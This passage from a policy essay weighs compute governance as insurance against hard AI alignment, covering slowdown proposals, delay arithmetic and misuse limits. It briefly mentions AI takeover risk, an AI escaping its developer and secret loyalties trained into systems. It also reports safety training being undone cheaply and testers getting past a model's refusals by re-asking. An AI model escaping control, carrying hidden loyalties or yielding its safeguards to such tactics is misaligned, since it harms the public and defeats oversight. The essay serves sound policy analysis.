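Supporters accept that this decision is the weak point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out a design for a global "Compute Pause Button", concludes that the design is within reach but the collective will is missing. Carlsmith calls political will the main bottleneck to serious restraint, though he thinks it might grow quickly as AI starts to change people's lives. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in his scenario with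 the most political will and at 75% in the one with the least. These are one researcher's judgements, and his scenarios also differ in how much effort AI companies make.

Infrastructure could increase political will as well as depend on it. Leaders may be more willing to order a slowdown if they can check that rivals are obeying it. In the model, better verification would then raise w along with s. But an unused agency could lose staff and influence, which would lower both.

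Unlike a fire, a hard world may not be easy to recognise. Barnett says that there are no clear points of no return, and that governments may learn of a threshold only after AI developers have crossed it. He concludes that governments should act early. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) suggests agreeing on triggers in advance, such as AI that can fully replace human scientists, or the first human death caused by the deliberate act of an unaligned system. Such triggers would make it harder for leaders to put off the decision. They would also need good tests, and Barnett warns that results on today's benchmarks are difficult to translate into a level of risk.

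Acting on weaker evidence also risks needless slowdowns. Suppose a slowdown in an easy world causes a loss of 25. If leaders who are quicker to act raise w from 0.2 to 0.4, the first term of the model doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. But if they also have a 20% chance of ordering a slowdown in an easy world, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 25 = 1.2, which cancels the gain. The model has no term for these false alarms, so it overstates the infrastructure's value unless B includes them.

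Insurance can also make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. A government that believes it can stop AI development at any time may allow companies to go faster or accept smaller safety margins. In the worked example, s × w is 0.06, so the infrastructure prevents the loss in 6% of hard worlds. If false confidence in the ability to stop development raised the chance of the same loss in hard worlds by six percentage points, it would cancel this benefit.

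Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers bear part of each loss or by charging careless customers more. Neither remedy would work well for a catastrophe that affected everyone. On the other hand, a developer who knew that the government could halt its training run might take more care, to avoid a halt. Whether this would outweigh the moral hazard probably depends on whether developers believe that the government would actually halt a run.

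### Three strategies for an uncertain world

Martin, Bullock and Katzke compare three broad strategies for transformative AI. Under cooperative development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead, and they use their lead to build defences against dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an allied coalition takes control of its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to a dominant position. A global moratorium slows or pauses frontier development everywhere, largely through international control of compute.

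Their preferences depend on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (levels 4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions; more case for strategic advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
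| Hard (levels 8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

The comparison assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. Martin, Bullock and Katzke, however, consider cooperative development the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest. They also think governments could move from cooperative development to either of the others, whereas a race for strategic advantage would destroy much of the trust the others need. They treat cooperative development as the default, if it can work, because they think it has the fewest risks of its own. They also count its flexibility in its favor, which is an argument from option value.

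Each cell of the table assumes that the difficulty and the timing are known. In the online comments, a reader objected that this hides the most important consideration. The reader argued that misalignment would be so much worse than a moratorium that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, unless it is fairly likely to prevent safe AI for ever. One of the paper's authors agreed that a full treatment of uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more than the table does, but added that a failed attempt could be just as disastrous. A country might give up its lead and then suffer from someone else's misaligned AI, having lost the chance to build defences against it.

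In the model's terms, the reader stressed the size of L and the author doubted s and w. Both points are sound, and together they support preparing for a moratorium more clearly than they support attempting one immediately. A country can prepare without losing its lead, whereas a half-effective moratorium could slow the most careful developers but not the others.

All three strategies use compute infrastructure, but they don't need the same parts of it. Cooperative development uses reporting requirements and other transparency measures. Strategic advantage uses export controls to keep chips from rivals. A moratorium needs limits on training compute and inspections that rival states trust. A record of who owns the chips and where they are would help with all three. Barnett goes further and argues that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is largely the same as that for halting it.

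He makes an exception for governments that accept much less assurance and rely mainly on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety policies. Martin, Bullock and Katzke think that liability rules and voluntary commitments might be enough for cooperative development if developers are responsible and progress is gradual. In the most favourable easy worlds, then, a government may have little use for close monitoring of compute, yet a claim of dominance depends most on monitoring being useful in those worlds.

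Usefulness for strategic advantage has drawbacks too. Anyone who expects a race for dominance to cause a war would count help with that race as a harm, which lowers B. Infrastructure built for such a race might also be unsuitable for a moratorium. A country can track its rivals' chips without letting anyone inspect its own, but its rivals would have little reason to stop training on those terms.

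## If alignment is hard: what a slowdown would require

With chip tracking, reporting thresholds and cloud customer checks, a government can learn who has a lot of compute and roughly what they do with it. To slow AI development, the government must also choose a limit, check that developers keep to it, act against those who don't, and decide when development may resume. Every step is harder between rival states than within one country, where the government has legal power over the companies.

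| Step | Within one country | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Registries and inspections are enough for most large sites | They cover declared sites only, so finding secret ones is a job for intelligence services |
| Know their use | Reports and cloud records go a long way, but companies that own their chips need auditors | Neither side will rely on the other's reports |
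| Agree a limit | A law or an executive order | A negotiated agreement |
| Verify compliance | Auditors inside the companies | Inspectors, plus technology that is not ready |
| Respond to breaches | Fines, prosecutions and loss of cloud access | Sanctions, sabotage or force |
| Permit development again | An independent regulator reviews the evidence | No reviewer that both sides trust |

The three instruments accomplish most of the first two steps domestically, but only part of them abroad. They also provide a unit for the limit, since an authority that already collects reports in FLOP can ban training runs above a given number of FLOP. They help much less with the later steps.

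Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about preventing breaches within a country, because governments already ban some kinds of research and serious enforcement deters most people. He thinks an agreement between states may have to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes. The parties could build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack if cooperation fails. This would make cheating less attractive but add a risk of war.

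He also thinks that plans for a slowdown should say how development would resume. He imagines a series of stages, each with its own safety standard, instead of one long pause. Within a country, a developer would submit a safety case to a regulator that builds no AI itself. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the developer's next system is safe enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in a similar way.

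Rival states have no such regulator. A safety case might reveal the leading country's most valuable algorithms, and members of an international review body might pass them to their own governments. Any secret project would then advance faster, and the slowdown could not last as long. States could share all their research, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also ban all further development, but Carlsmith expects fewer countries to join such an agreement.

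### What the main proposals would limit

Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, described earlier, is meant to make a worldwide halt possible. The Compute Pause Button, from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, has a narrower target. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has published two more proposals. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) covers only American companies, and *AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China.

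| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | All dangerous development and deployment, perhaps for decades | The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states | Worldwide monitoring of compute, legal powers and a chain of command |
| Compute Pause Button | Training runs above a compute threshold | A national regulator or treaty body | Chip registries, customer checks, export controls and limits built into chips |
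| US pacing | Companies' research compute, the models they use for research, or their total risk | The US government | Auditors with extensive access to the companies |
| Plan A | New training at first, then the pace of progress | National regulators, under a US–Chinese agreement | Declared data centres, verification hardware and open research |

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped its developer. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium of years or decades. The United States might pause alone at first, which would show other countries that it took the danger seriously, and use its lead to negotiate. But the Off Switch is still a research agenda of about 400 questions, including how to design it in detail. Another open question is which parts governments must build well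 in advance and which they could add at short notice, and the first premise of the insurance argument depends on the answer.

Ramiah and colleagues' Compute Pause Button includes an "offline licensing" scheme, which would give each chip a budget of operations. Once a chip had used up its budget, it would stop or slow down unless an authority renewed its licence. They report an estimate that firmware updates could add this to existing chips after less than a year of research, but they rate this version's resistance to tampering as low. Tamper-proof caps would need several years of research and new or modified hardware. A developer could also evade a limit on individual chips by splitting one large run into many small ones.

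An expert panel would lower the Pause Button's compute threshold as algorithms improved. Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute threshold to testing directly for danger because tests can miss unknown kinds of failure.

The proposals for pacing US companies need far less new technology. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies could use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. A milder version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so they would gain little by using that compute to get ahead of competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether each experiment was really about safety.

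A third option would let companies use an AI model in their research only after a set period, such as nine months, had passed since it finished training. Under a fourth, independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option in principle, because it would reward companies for reducing danger and not just for going slowly. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked.

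Competition from China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after a US halt, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A longer slowdown would require China to hold back too.

Plan A is an attempt to secure a slowdown. In the scenario, countries delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts) from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) explains that countries would first declare their compute and stop all new training, probably by verifying that their chips were only running existing models. They would then negotiate longer-term rules. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), stress that each country would regulate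 its own companies while the others checked the results.

Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects run openly. But 1% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 200,000, enough for six simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the faster of the two chip speeds used earlier. A secret project could also catch up more easily under a complete halt than under Plan A, because under Plan A other developers would still be advancing.

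This is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. The other is that a pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and the race would then resume. Plan A carries a similar risk. It lets the stock of chips grow while holding back algorithmic progress, so if the agreement failed, countries could suddenly use all those chips for training. The scenario therefore includes arrangements to destroy the chips. A commenter on the project's announcement preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years.

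### How long the preparations would take

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have production systems or working prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and the rest are "speculative". Ansari then assessed how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies.

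Domestic regulation could use cloud records, customer checks and the power to refuse access, which are available now or need only engineering. A treaty would rely mainly on six mechanisms. Four still require R&D: chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, secure processors that verify a chip's activity, and hardware off-switches. The other two, physical inspections and controls on the chip supply chain, are at least partly ready. Treaty inspectors could therefore start some work immediately, but they could not watch every site continuously. These readiness ratings are Ansari's reading of published work, not a survey of engineers, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

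Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The total is five and a half to eight years, so work that began at the start of 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

The warning time could be much shorter. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. As an example, they suppose that AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would follow 18 months later. A government that waited for the first milestone would have roughly a quarter of the time it needed, even on the fastest schedule for new chips. If these forecasts are about right, then the first premise, that it will be too late to start building by the time society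 learns how hard alignment is, is true of this hardware. But a government that started today would also finish too late, or only just in time.

The premise looks much weaker for a slowdown within the United States. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require one now with "essentially no further preparation", although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Even an international pause may be possible at short notice, but each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips so that the others could be confident it was complying. That would interrupt services for many users and put leaders under pressure to end the pause quickly.

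Preparation is therefore valuable mainly because it makes a long slowdown economically sustainable, and less because it makes a slowdown possible. Governments also have options between a crude shutdown and a new generation of chips. They could update the firmware on existing chips, or fit existing data centres with devices that check that the chips are only running finished models. Both would be faster than waiting for new chips to replace old ones, though a determined state could defeat updated firmware more easily.

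### When delay is worth having

A slowdown that works is still a mistake if the delay does more harm than good. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, each year of delay means some of them die before they can benefit. Bostrom concluded that the best length of delay depends on how fast the danger falls, and that it is a few years at most even if the initial danger is very high.

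A simple version of this reasoning fits in one line. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, *r′* the risk if they wait a year, and *h* the chance of dying from something else during that year. Waiting is worthwhile if

r − r′ > h × (1 − r′)

The left side is the safety gained by waiting. The right side is the chance of dying during the year and so missing a future that would have gone well.

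Bostrom sets *h* at 2.5% a year, assuming that people have on average 40 years left to live. Carlsmith's 0.75% is the share of the world's population that dies each year, roughly 60 million of 8 billion people. Carlsmith's figure seems the better guide for a delay of a few years, since most deaths among people now alive are decades away. He also considers it a serious moral omission to leave out future generations. For them, the relevant *h* is the chance that another existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation's prospects first, which he puts at 0.1% a year. His break-even range of 0.1 to 1 percentage point is based on his rates of 0.1% and 0.75%.

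The choice of *h* makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from misaligned AI starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year.

| Background risk per year | Best length of delay |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, people alive today) | 3 years |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, people alive today) | 7 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, civilisation as a whole) | 14 years |

The background risk could also rise during the delay if AI made biological weapons easier to build, or fall if existing AI tools improved medicine or defences against pandemics. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with campaigners who would restrain AI even at a misalignment risk of 1% or less, or until someone can formally prove it safe.

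This arithmetic assumes steady progress, which may be wrong in the hardest worlds. At levels 8 and 9 of Martin's scale, the risk might hardly change for years and then drop sharply after a breakthrough. Suppose it stayed at 80% for ten years and then fell to 10%. Someone applying the rule one year at a time would not wait at all. Yet with an annual background risk of 0.75%, waiting ten years would raise the chance of living to see a good outcome from 20% to about 83%. With Bostrom's 2.5%, the chance would still rise to about 70%.

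In such a world a short pause might achieve nothing, and a long one is much harder to sustain. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could use controls on compute to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years. He doubts the controls would work for decades, partly because better algorithms would steadily reduce the compute that a secret project needed. The second premise, that the infrastructure makes a useful slowdown possible when alignment is hard, is most plausible for problems that a few more years of research could solve.

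### Political will and the stag hunt

A sceptic can accept everything so far and reply that a slowdown lacks support from key decision makers, not infrastructure. Barnett and Scher themselves call that support the most difficult hurdle. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's creators give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The domestic case also supports the sceptic, because if the United States could already pace its companies with almost no preparation, a lack of preparation isn't what is stopping it.

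The usual reply is that infrastructure can increase political will. Carlsmith points out that people are less likely to set up a system of restraint if they expect it to fail. Political will can also appear suddenly after a disaster and fade within months, and a government that already had trained auditors and a tested procedure could use that time better than one that had to develop them. There is already some demand for this preparation, as more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

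The value of better tools depends on what each side wants. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. People often compare the race instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

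To turn these risks into payoffs, suppose that a surviving world is worth 1 if your country leads it, 0.5 if the rival does and 0.75 if they share power. Extinction is worth 0, and if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your best choice is to do whatever the rival does. With these numbers, holding back is better if you are at least 46% confident that the rival will hold back too. Carlsmith emphasizes showing a credible willingness to cooperate, but verification should be especially valuable here because it can raise each side's confidence above 46%.

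The result changes if leaders think alignment is easy. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% if either side rushes to build superintelligence and 2% if neither does. Against a rival that holds back, rushing has a payoff of 0.95, compared with 0.735 for restraint. Rushing is also better against a rival that rushes. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so each side would want to cheat even if it were certain the other was complying. Verification would have to come with penalties large enough to change the payoffs. Infrastructure is therefore most likely to produce a slowdown when leaders on both sides already believe alignment is hard. If inspectors could monitor chips but not research on algorithms, the race might continue secretly in that research.

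Even two governments that want to hold back must agree on terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that verification cannot settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits or who inspects sites with military links. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, so it is attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington. China would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment.

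Some preparation can go ahead before anyone settles these disputes. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended in 2026 that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, set up hardware for testing it and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents the same programme as worthwhile across a wide range of views about AI. The United States could build such a data centre without China's agreement, but it would reassure Beijing only if Chinese experts could try to cheat it.

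## If alignment is easy: can it limit misuse?

If alignment is easy, safety researchers won't need the extra time a slowdown would give them, and the infrastructure for governing compute will need other benefits to be worth its cost. Supporters often point to limiting misuse, meaning harm by people whose AI does exactly what they want.

### Why misuse would remain

Most developers intend their models to refuse criminal requests, but even an aligned model often can't tell what a request is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used the company's model Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles while telling customers they were talking to real people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing product, and Claude followed them in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

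People who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack worked on an open-weight model and on a closed one whose developer let customers train it further. Easy alignment might even help criminals, since methods that reliably make a model follow its developer's wishes would also work for a criminal who retrained it.

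Misuse may also grow because one person can now do the work of a team. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. According to Anthropic, a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

### How much compute misuse needs

Compute rules are most useful against misuse that starts with training a new frontier model, because so few organisations can obtain enough chips that an authority could know every one of them. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

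Training a narrow model is much harder to notice. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's would need at most about 32 chips for 90 days. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will probably need other methods for small but dangerous systems, such as specialised military AI.

Someone could also do harm by running many copies of an existing model at once, for example to attack thousands of computer networks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model when it appeared in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Using 40 chips per copy would leave some room for the text the model is working on, so a hundred copies would need 4,000 chips. Each copy could serve many agents simultaneously.

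Over 90 days, those 4,000 chips would use 8.6 million chip-hours, an eighth of the threshold of about 69 million for the customer checks described earlier. To catch such a campaign, a government would need a separate, lower threshold for running models, which would also cover many companies that just have a popular chatbot.

Many large campaigns need much less than this. The dating studio's invented profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and reached at least 25,000 people. If each message used 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the total would be about 4.7 billion. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a price of about $85 per 100 million tokens for a leading closed model. At that price, the messages would have cost the studio around $4,000.

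Asking a model for advice takes almost no compute. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to write an entire grant application for sensitive virus research in about an hour. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists involved meant any harm. But someone who did would use no more compute, so no compute threshold could distinguish their use from millions of hours of harmless use.

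### A large customer, a stolen model and a home computer

| Case | Chips needed | What the infrastructure could do |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown customer rents a large cluster | Thousands to tens of thousands | Identify the customer, ask about the purpose and cut off access |
| A group runs a stolen frontier model at scale | Perhaps 40 per copy, and thousands for a large campaign | Detect a large rental if the threshold is low enough |
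| A person runs an open-weight model at home | One | Almost nothing |

The unknown customer is the case that know-your-customer rules (KYC) suit best, because the cloud company controls the chips.

Misuse is harder to limit if the model is stolen. Compute rules don't prevent theft, which depends on the developer's security. To run the stolen model, a criminal group without chips might have to rent them and risk discovery, but if one cloud company closed the group's account, the group could copy the weights to another. A hostile government could use its own data centre.

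Attackers can also steal compute. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected China-linked spies put an open-weight model inside cloud systems they had already broken into. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over other people's poorly protected models. In these cases, a customer check would identify the victim, who holds the account, rather than the attacker.

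Heim thought data centres would notice stolen capacity, because they run close to full and an intruder would displace paying work. That seems right for thousands of chips, but a small job might escape attention. Heim himself mentions malware that mined cryptocurrency on only 20% of a computer's processing power so that the owner would not notice.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The danger from a person with a home computer depends on how good the available models are. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model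 nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months in general ability as of May 2026, and six to seven months in cyber skills as of October. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

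A lag of a few months can still mean a big difference in ability. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured, from two closed models, and GLM-5.2 matched only earlier models. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested Kimi K3 together. Aspen Digital reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

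Hardware adds to the delay for an individual. Kimi K3 would need about five servers with eight chips each, which a small company could rent but few people have at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming chip costing under $2,500 lagged the best models by 6 to 12 months, and possibly longer in real use. If that still holds, an individual can privately run something like last year's best AI. Renting the 40 chips for Kimi K3 for a year would use only 0.5% of the 69 million chip-hours.

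Open models are also cheap to misuse. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Compute governance could affect home users only before a model's release, because nobody can recall copies of the weights afterward. Training a leading open-weight model takes a large cluster, so an authority that knew about the training run could require safety tests before release or forbid publication of the weights. One such decision might prevent more misuse than any number of checks on users.

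This would require a law on release as well as the means to monitor compute, and the law would face strong opposition. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter in July urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and that OpenAI and Google signed later. Because the leading open-weight models discussed here are Chinese, a purely American law would not apply to their developers.

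### How known offenders got access

In Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026, the offenders mostly needed access to a model rather than chips. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Members of an extortion ring used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. The dating studio bought access from unauthorised resellers.

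A few offenders did use hardware they chose themselves. Some Russian freelancers designing a drone swarm rented a machine with graphics chips to train an image classifier. A Chinese military researcher ran a separate model on an internal network. Nothing suggests that either project came near a reporting threshold.

This sample is biased because Anthropic only sees people who use its own models. Although its cases can't show how much misuse happens on private machines or rented clusters, they show that serious misuse at scale already happens without any large purchase of compute. The cases are not isolated. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only some of the accounts it banned.

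Controls on the models themselves had some success. Anthropic's biological filters forced one researcher to use its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. But the operator of a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude got back in within days of a ban. The operator then used more permissive models for the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic concluded that filters aren't enough and that companies should offer the most sensitive biological abilities only to users they have vetted. That would be a kind of KYC for people who use models rather than people who rent chips.

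Identity checks have weaknesses wherever companies apply them. One criminal group in Anthropic's report used automated tools to pass identity verification on online exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine checks and took over their verified sessions. Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers also register their own legitimate cloud resources. A customer can also divide its work among many accounts. Anthropic linked more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to one Chinese company's campaign to copy Claude's abilities.

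### What banks' customer checks catch

We have little public evidence on how often cloud companies' checks catch dangerous AI users, so the best guide is the experience of banks. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, covered 19 financial institutions. In 2017 those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the authorities roughly 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the typical institution that kept track, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

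If that 4% applied to all the reports, there would have been about 25,600 follow-ups, or one for every 625 alerts. The institutions spent around $2.4 billion a year on these duties and on enforcing sanctions, or $3,750 per report and about $94,000 per follow-up. The true cost per useful report is probably lower, because the survey came from an industry that wants lighter rules and because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

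The effect on crime is harder to measure but looks small. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure doesn't include deterrence, because nobody can count the people who were deterred.

Cloud companies have an easier job than banks if the threshold is high. A bank has to find small suspicious payments among millions of customers. A cloud company looking for frontier training runs might have only a few dozen customers to examine, and could afford to investigate each one thoroughly. At $94,000 each, 30 investigations would cost less than $3 million. But if the government lowered the threshold to find people who run models at scale, cloud companies would have more customers to examine and their work would become more like a bank's. To detect someone asking a model for advice,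 they would have to check almost every customer.

### Resilience or restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject restricted access as the main defence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check who sent it, where its links lead and how many people received it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to become more oppressive as AI gets cheaper to build, and worry that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure.

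Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued since 2023 for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. These measures work against attackers using home computers, whom compute rules can't reach. They would also help against natural pandemics and ordinary data theft, so they are a strong alternative use for any money governments would spend on compute infrastructure.

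Gomes objects that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and the authorities will see less than before. He proposes letting people share models widely and building safeguards into the chips. These safeguards might help in data centres, but they would not cover the chips already in people's homes unless governments extended the controls to ordinary computers.

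The usual reply is that defenders need time and restrictions can provide it. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best AI before attackers get something similar without safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A few extra months with the stronger models would let defenders find and repair more flaws before attackers have similar ones.

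People disagree about whether defenders can keep up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can be used against millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because large technology companies can update their systems quickly and hospitals often run old ones.

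The two approaches are compatible, as Buterin's own position shows. In January 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two while society prepared. Heim likewise expected limits on compute to gain some years, after which protection would have to come from stronger AI in legitimate hands. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favors openness but still calls for public investment in monitoring and responding to misuse.

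Extra time would probably be most valuable in biology, because developing vaccines or improving ventilation in buildings takes much longer than releasing a software fix, which a company can do overnight. But biological misuse may need only a conversation with a capable model or a small specialised one, and these are the uses that compute rules are least able to detect. The infrastructure would help mainly if governments used it to delay the open release of models with dangerous biological skills.

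If alignment is easy, the infrastructure plausibly reduces the chance that an unknown group trains a frontier model for harmful purposes. A lower threshold could also make it riskier for criminals without their own chips to rent compute for large operations. Both effects would be worth having, but most of the misuse documented so far required neither training a frontier model nor renting compute on a large scale. The third premise's claim about misuse is therefore true in a limited form, and it is a much better argument for checking customers at the largest clusters than for building a system that could halt AI development worldwide.

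## Power concentration: does the infrastructure spread power or gather it?

Supporters of compute governance also claim that it would stop a few companies or states from gaining too much power, while critics fear it would give too much power to whoever runs the infrastructure. Both sides have the same tools in mind. A government that knows about every large cluster can expose a secret AI project, but it also knows which clusters to close if it wants to weaken its opponents.

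### Whom an aligned AI obeys

If an AI's developers intend to seize power, easy alignment helps them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse to carry out orders, and AI that replaced them would remove this check. The three researchers identify several ways this could go wrong:

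- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone involved in training an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which would remain when other organisations, such as the army, began to use the system.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking. They might use it to take over enough of a country's autonomous weapons to decide a constitutional crisis.

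Personal and secret loyalties both depend on training methods that work. If alignment is hard, a general could not count on an AI army to obey, and trying to build one anyway might cause a different disaster. If alignment is easy, the army would obey, but the same methods could also make AI refuse to help with a coup, so much would depend on who chose the AI's instructions and who could check them.

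Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which alignment is achievable and one project is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over how its AI behaved. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice. Forethought accepts that this is speculative. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government has far more physical force and could step in, whereas a government's own project would face no such constraint at home.

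### Who has the compute now

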